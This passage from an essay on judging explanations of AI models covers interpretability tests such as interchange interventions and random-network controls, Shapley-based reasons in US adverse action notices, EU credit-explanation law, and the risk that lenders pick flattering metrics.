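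- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since every layer preserves the input, a complicated enough map can itself compute the algorithm's intermediate values. An IIA of 100% may then reflect what the map can compute instead of what the network can.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, IIA came close to 100% only for the fully trained model.

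In practice, one algorithm's IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map on the task with pairs of objects. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were not powerful enough. In the sentence task, the map also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. This failure suggests a way to recognise bad alignments, but because of the theorem, a perfect IIA is still poor evidence unless researchers restrict the map.

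### A dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used tested many brain regions without correcting for chance, it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since feature attribution, circuit discovery and several other methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

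The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate:

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

B is the number of random networks, and r is the number of those that the explanation fits at least as well as it fits the real network. If r is 4 and B is 100, then p = 5/101, or about 0.05. A small p means that the explanation rarely fits random networks as well as it fits the real one. If every random network reached an IIA of 100%, as Sutter and colleagues' language models did, p would be 1.

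The test changes the conclusions from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. Probes could read the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of the language model BERT far better than chance, but no layer gave significantly better results than 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The layers that failed may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and remains after they pass through a random network.

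Random controls can show that a finding depends on training, but not that an explanation is the only one. The circuits with A alone and B alone could both pass such a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. Adding questions can only reduce the set of explanations that answer all of them correctly. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them.

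### Realism and its constraints

Realists think a network really implements a particular algorithm, so they treat multiple explanations as a sign that the tests are too weak. Sutter and colleagues suggest allowing only linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify whatever it omits. The example with A and B supports adding such constraints, because a better test gives the right answer there.

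These constraints are hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some networks encode concepts non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that encoded a causal variable that way. Linear maps also seem more trustworthy because their results followed the language model's actual performance more closely, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formalize this intuition.

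Agreement between methods is another possible constraint. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, recommend it but warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they also require each method to give consistent results in similar cases. Methods can meet both requirements and still be wrong if they share a weakness. For example, any method that disables one unit at a time will find that neither A nor B matters.

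Geiger and colleagues take a less demanding position. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but deny that all of these algorithms explain its behaviour well. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the relations, they should also succeed with arrows once they can tell up from down. A good explanation predicts such successes, so Sutter and colleagues' map, which failed on new names, would provide a poor one. But two explanations can make the same predictions about every new case tried so far.

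### No single true decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of many features, find broader or narrower features depending on their settings. Many researchers see this as a failure to find the real features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where a neuron's firing can be treated as a single step in one mechanism and can also be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. They would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and control the network.

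This works well for network 2, whose two explanations differ only in detail. It doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they held fixed both the goal and the way of simplifying the network. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" describe the network at the same level, and both are false.

### Choosing by explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They propose choosing between such explanations by their virtues, which they define as features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from several philosophical traditions and give formulas for many of them. For an explanation E:

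- **Accuracy:** P(data that researchers used to develop E | E)
- **Fruitfulness:** P(new data | E)
- **Hard to vary:** no small change to E increases log(accuracy) − complexity

An alignment that fails on new names does poorly on fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that circuit explanations are testable but poor at unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately and pay little attention to the parts circuits share. They rate compact proofs highly, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the network's accuracy. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. In 2025, however, nobody knew how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

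Simplicity is harder to apply, partly because its measures can rank explanations differently. One can count an explanation's parts, measure the length of its description or find the shortest program that generates it. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn in ways that compress information, which is a better reason to expect networks to work simply than people's preference for simple explanations, which is no evidence at all. But networks also contain redundant pathways, and a preference for simplicity may lead researchers to leave one out. Researchers cannot use any explanatory virtue to choose between A and B, since exchanging them changes nothing about the network.

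### Judging explanations by their use

Pragmatists can accept several explanations as long as each is useful for a particular task. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may activate "dormant" pathways, which the network does not normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. This reply is reasonable if researchers only want prediction and control, but it does not show how the network normally works.

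An explanation's usefulness for one task is also a poor guide to its usefulness for another. Someone who believes that only A matters can correctly predict every applicant's score. But if they try to remove the penalty for delinquencies by disabling A, nothing will change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism but points out that tests of usefulness need random controls too, because otherwise an explanation may appear useful for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

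### Many explanations and one concept

A neural network can have many correct mechanistic explanations even if there is only one concept of explanation. Méloux and colleagues applied one fixed set of criteria at a time, and thousands of explanations passed. Similarly, a theorem can have many correct proofs even though mathematicians have only one concept of proof.

A monist can accept both accounts of network 2, since they are compatible. If two explanations contradict each other, a monist has to say that at least one is false, even if both have passed every test so far. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is more troublesome for a monist who thinks that correct information about dependence is enough for an explanation. Geiger and colleagues point out that even a very contrived alignment gives correct answers to every what-if question that arises from the algorithm. A monist who wants to deny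 that such an alignment explains the network's behaviour needs a further condition, such as a limit on the maps or success with new inputs. The theorem therefore counts against the counterfactual theory as a complete standard, but a monist can still hold that there is a single standard.

The number of circuits gives little support to pluralism about concepts of explanation. The dispute over contrived alignments is more promising, because two people could know everything about a network and still disagree about whether such an alignment explains its behaviour. But they might disagree only because they want the explanation for different purposes, as Geiger and colleagues suggest. None of these studies tested whether people with the same purpose would still disagree.

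The purpose-first view gets more support, because the choice of questions affects which explanations pass. An explanation that has to guide changes to the network must include B. One that only has to predict scores can mention just A, but no explanation can correctly claim that only A matters, whatever its purpose.

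## How to choose metrics for a given explanation

Sound metrics can conflict because they test different claims, so no metric is best in general. The choice has to start from a particular explanation and what people will do with it. A tester can then proceed in seven steps:

1. State the question that the explanation answers, including its contrast.
2. Name the audience and what they will use the answer for.
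3. Write down exactly what the explanation claims about the model.
4. Choose an accuracy test that matches the claim.
5. Choose an outcome metric that matches the use.
6. Run both metrics on random and placebo explanations too.
7. Report the scores separately, with the reason for each choice.

### Why each step is needed

If the contrast isn't stated, two testers may test answers to different questions. For example, one may compare the denied applicant with applicant B and the other with applicant C. Many accuracy tests replace an applicant's features with another applicant's, so the choice of that other applicant determines which question is being tested.

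An explanation's intended use affects which form is suitable. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. Doctors' needs also differ, since those in emergency care look for immediate causes they can change, while those in preventive medicine look for more distant ones, such as lifestyle.

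The claim needs writing down because a short explanation can have several meanings. A notice that gives "past delinquency and many recent inquiries" as the reasons for the loan denial could mean any of these:

| Possible claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without both features, the lender would have approved the loan | Remove both | True (score 4) |
| These features were enough for a denial | Remove everything else | False (score 5.5) |
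| Correcting either entry alone would help more than correcting any other | Remove each feature separately | False |
| They have the largest Shapley shares of the difference from the reference applicant | Recalculate the shares | True |

The lender should also find out how applicants interpret the notice. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2021 that an explanation should be faithful to the causal story people attribute to it. The lender could show the notice to some applicants and ask which of the four claims they think it makes. If many choose a false one, the lender should rewrite the notice, even if the claim it meant to make is true.

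Once the claim is definite, the tester has much less choice about how to test its accuracy. They make the change the claim describes and run the model.

An accurate explanation may not help anyone, so the tester also needs an outcome metric that measures whether people can do what the explanation is meant to help them do. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, and Mattioli and Pelillo warn that evaluations in medicine go wrong when evaluators treat satisfaction or plausibility as trust.

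Random explanations can show that an accuracy test is too easy. In the loan example, removing any two of the four features turns the denial into an approval, so a notice that names two features at random will always pass a test of whether the lender would have approved the loan without them. The notice's claim is true, but passing the test is no evidence that the lender chose its reasons well. Placebo explanations provide a similar check for outcome metrics. If applicants do equally well with a notice that only tells them they did not meet the lender's requirements, the reasons in the real notice have not helped them.

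The tester should score a letter's clarity and accuracy separately, so that a high score for clarity doesn't offset a low score for accuracy. The tester should also publish the reasons for each choice, because outsiders can dispute a reason more easily than a number alone.

### What US lenders must tell applicants

Shanklin and colleagues use US adverse action notices to show how a legal setting can narrow the choice of metric. A lender must send one of these notices, stating the "principal reasons" for its decision, when it denies credit or makes some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Congress introduced this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it.

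The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives an applicant to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method for selecting reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues these rules, changed Regulation B in 2026. The new version took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group. That test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the consumer-law organisation NCLC, which criticised the change. In 2025, the bureau had already withdrawn guidance confirming that lenders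 using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons.

Neither change removed the duty to send notices, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the accuracy requirements also remain. The ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remains too. Lawmakers expected notices to discourage such discrimination because lenders would have to explain themselves, but this works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Notices are also meant to educate applicants so they can correct errors and improve later applications.

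The law therefore settles the early steps of the procedure. The question is why the lender denied the application rather than approving it. The main audience is the applicant, who may want to correct or improve their record. But the law does not define "principal reason", so the lender still has to decide what to claim in its notice.

### How one bank selects reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method has four steps:

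1. Group related features into factors that the bank can describe to applicants, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved reference profile.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and the reference among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

To find out what this method treats as a good notice, Shanklin and colleagues derived a metric that ranks notices of equal length in the same order:

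faithfulness(N) = Corr(s(x) − s(x without G), share of N's factors that are in G)

N is the set of factors that the notice names, and s is the model's score. G is a group of factors that the tester replaces with the reference values. The tester tries many groups and records how far the score falls for each one and what share of the named factors the group contains. A notice does well if the score falls further for groups that contain a larger share of the named factors. The formula gives most weight to very small and very large groups, which makes its ranking match the Shapley ranking.

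The table shows the metric's results for three notices about the denied loan. The reference is an applicant who has none of the four features. The last column gives the average fall in the score when someone corrects only one of the named factors.

| Factors in the notice | Average Shapley share | Correlation | Average fall from one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
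| Short history, delinquency | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 |

The bank's method would choose delinquency and inquiries. This is the worst of the six pairs by the size of individual corrections, on which a random pair would average 3.375. Whether the choice is good depends on which of these quantities makes a factor a principal reason.

### A reference applicant near the threshold

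The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of metric. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature, although their method allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an approved reference close to the approval threshold, for three reasons:

- The notice has to explain why the lender denied the loan rather than approving it, so the comparison should be with what approval required.
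- One of Regulation B's example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.
- Applicants who want to qualify need to know where they fell short of the requirement, not how they differ from an ideal customer.

In the loan model, the highest score that still leads to approval is 5.5. Moving the reference there changes the reasons completely:

| Features of the approved reference | Their score | Shapley shares | Factors to name |
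|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | History 2, utilisation 2, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | History 2, utilisation 2 | Short history, high utilisation |
| Short history, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | Utilisation 4 | High utilisation |

Applicants with a late payment and many inquiries can still get a loan from this lender, so these two features do not separate the denied applicant from someone who only just qualified. A notice that names high utilisation identifies an entry the applicant could correct to get approved, whereas correcting the late payment alone would not lead to approval.

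The argument supports a range of references. The two references that score 5.5 give different notices, so the lender needs a rule for choosing between or combining them. If the lender chooses a new reference for every applicant, it can choose the reasons it prefers to give.

### Why interacting factors remain unsettled

A near-threshold reference does not settle how to treat factors that act together, such as short history and high utilisation. The Shapley method splits their joint 4 points between them, which avoids counting the points twice. This is a good reason to rank factors by their Shapley shares if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score, but Regulation B does not require that interpretation. The notice does not have to include numbers, so it does not need to divide the score among the factors.

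The educational purpose is a reason not to split the joint effect. Splitting it produces a two-reason notice that omits utilisation, so nothing prompts the applicant to check that entry, even though correcting it would lower the score by 4.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a different model adds 4 points if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation, or both, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors would score zero. The Shapley method gives each factor 2, which is more sensible. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting provides reasons for using each method but no rule for choosing between them.

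A lender could sometimes avoid the problem by treating the interacting features as one factor. "A short credit history combined with high utilisation" would have a Shapley share of 4, more than delinquency or inquiries, and it would describe the model accurately. But this only works if the lender knows which features interact and can describe the combination briefly. A large network may have too many interactions for that. Grouping is another choice that affects which reasons applicants see.

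### Testing the notice on people

Shanklin and colleagues examine accuracy only, so the lender still needs an outcome metric. To test whether a notice helps people correct errors, researchers could give participants the notice, the true financial facts and a credit record with one planted error that caused the denial, then measure how many participants find the error. Other participants would get a placebo notice or one that names random factors. If the error is in the utilisation entry, a notice about delinquency and inquiries might do worse than the placebo because it directs attention elsewhere.

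Testing whether notices help prevent discrimination requires a different method. Researchers could give auditors notices from two simulated lenders, only one of which uses a protected characteristic, and measure how often the auditors identify that lender. A lender should report both results instead of averaging them, because a notice could help applicants find errors without helping auditors find discrimination.

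### A developer with the same model

A developer who suspects a fault in the loan model might instead ask why high utilisation counts against some applicants but not others. The answer concerns many applications, so testing it on one denial near the threshold is not enough. The developer could test a claim about the formula on all 16 possible combinations of features. Interchange interventions would be the right accuracy test for a claim about a unit inside the network.

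The effects of removing each feature separately are more useful here than Shapley shares. They add up to 4 points more than the applicant's score, which shows that some features interact. Shapley shares always add up to the difference in scores, so their total cannot reveal this. The best outcome metric is whether the developer can correct the fault and improve the model's decisions on new applications. The developer might reasonably prefer an explanation that no applicant could follow, if it passes these tests.

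### Labels with several scores

*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley et al., 2022) proposes a label for explanations, similar to a nutrition label. It would state the explanation's purpose and score its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (level of detail) and faithfulness. Like the seven-step procedure, the paper rejects a single score for every purpose. For example, if a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, its developer, its passenger and a court all need different explanations.

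A label for an AI explanation should give the claim and the test beside any faithfulness score. Unlike a gram of fat on a food label, a faithfulness score has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the claim being tested. A single unexplained score would also hide conflicts such as the one between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Gilpin and colleagues give the example of an explanation method that is 85% faithful, meaning that 15% of its explanations misrepresent the model. This score could help a bank compare two products. It is much less useful to a denied applicant, who cannot tell whether their own explanation is faithful.

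Their recommended levels are also questionable. They suggest high faithfulness for developers and regulators but low faithfulness for the people affected by a decision, whose explanations should support confidence. A low level would be unacceptable for an adverse action notice. The recommendation also conflicts with their own warning about systems that gain people's trust without deserving it. People affected by a decision may need less detail than developers, but the details they get should be just as accurate.

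Readers of a label also need a way to check the scores. Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, one of whom wanted the system to explain how it obtained each score. The researchers built a tool that shows three scores, and the evidence behind them, for each explanation of an answer about an image. In a study with 16 AI researchers and practitioners, participants found more potential problems when using this tool than when using a spreadsheet-like display, although some preferred the simpler display. This result is encouraging for expert reviewers, but it doesn't establish that applicants would benefit from a label.

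### What EU law requires

EU law has a stronger requirement to explain how a system used someone's data. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

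SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) quotes the ruling as requiring "the procedure and principles actually applied". People must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Neither the algorithm nor a description of every computational step is enough. A printout of a network's weights would therefore not meet this requirement, even though some philosophers would call it an explanation. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that companies with trade secrets to protect have to raise the matter with a court or authority, which then weighs their interests against the customer's.

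Under the ruling, a bare list of two factors probably does not tell an EU customer how the company used their data, though it may satisfy Regulation B. The accuracy test should therefore cover claims about how each item affected the result. The outcome metric should measure whether people can identify grounds for a challenge, as well as whether they can repeat the explanation. Even a perfect description of the model may not reveal whether its decision was wrong. SmarterArticles reports that German researchers have found this limitation in the most popular explanation methods.

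Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of one of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The 2025 ruling concerned automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when a person makes the decision with a model's help.

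An amending law of July 2026 delayed the main rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list it among the delayed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the law also delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design later changes significantly.

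In France, applicants denied credit after an automated analysis have been able to request an explanation and a human review since 20 November 2026, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

None of these rules specifies a metric. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) studied an early draft of the AI Act and recommended that metrics should help people assess risks, suit every type of AI system the Act covers, adapt to different users' goals, and be understandable and open to inspection. It is hard for one metric to do all this. For example, a test of a claim about a network's units cannot apply to a system without such units. The recommendations work better as requirements for the whole procedure, which can use different metrics for different systems.

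### Choosing the metric that flatters the explanation

The strongest objection to using different metrics for different purposes is that a company can test its explanation with many metrics and report only the one that favours it. Suppose two explanation methods are equally good, and each of five independent metrics is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that at least one metric favours the company's method is:

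1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Metrics are not independent in practice, but a company can also vary the reference applicant and how it groups and removes features. Shanklin and colleagues cite research finding that providers can use the ambiguity of explanations to select ones that are hard to contest. A lender may find it most convenient to give a reason that the applicant cannot change or dispute.

An obvious remedy is for the company to fix the metrics before it sees any scores. It would record the question, the claim, the tests, the reference applicant and the result that would count as a failure, and later publish all the results. This prevents it from searching for a favourable score afterwards.

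Fixing the metrics in advance is not enough if the company already knows which metric its method will do well on. The correlation metric that Shanklin and colleagues derived is an extreme case, because the Wells Fargo method, by construction, always selects the notice that this metric ranks highest. A bank using that method could commit to the metric years in advance and still learn nothing from the result. The company should therefore have to justify each metric by what the explanation is used for, without appealing to the method that produced it. An outside auditor should be able to reject that justification and repeat the tests. Sovrano and colleagues' demand for open metrics is most useful for this kind of audit.

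A minimum standard of accuracy gives further protection. An explanation fails if any of its claims is false of the model, however well it scores on other metrics. A letter that wrongly blames low income would fail even if applicants found it clear and fair. Sovrano and colleagues treat truth as separate from explainability and allow that a wrong explanation can be of high quality, so a good explainability score on their approach cannot replace an accuracy test.

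But a minimum standard does not always determine which explanation to give. "Without the delinquency and inquiries, we would have approved the loan" and "with lower utilisation, we would have approved the loan" are both true. A lender could still give the less helpful one, and we could object only by appealing to the purpose of the notice.

These remedies make the objection manageable, and giving up pluralism would not remove it. A monist also has to choose a contrast and a specification, so a dishonest company would still have plenty of room to choose favorable ones. Pluralism does give the company one more excuse, because even when the question and the claim are fixed, it can say it is using a different but legitimate standard. The company should therefore have to name its standard in advance too.

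### Where the three views give different advice

Supporters of all three views can follow most of the procedure, but they would interpret some of its results differently.

| Issue | One-concept view | Several-concepts view | Purpose-first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the question and contrast first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Match the accuracy test to the claim | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the purpose requires accuracy |
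| A clear explanation makes a false claim about the model | It is not a genuine explanation | It fails one standard but may meet another | It fails if the purpose requires accuracy |
| An accurate explanation helps nobody | It is still an explanation, but badly presented | It may fail a standard that requires understanding | It is a bad explanation for that purpose |
| Two metrics still conflict after testers fix the question and claim | Look for an error or a remaining difference in specification | Accept that both may be right | Ask which result matters for the use |

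These differences matter little in practice for an adverse action notice, because the law requires the notice to be accurate whatever philosophers would call it. They matter more when no rule sets a minimum standard, as with the comforting but false story that Nyrup and Robinson imagine for a coma patient's relatives.
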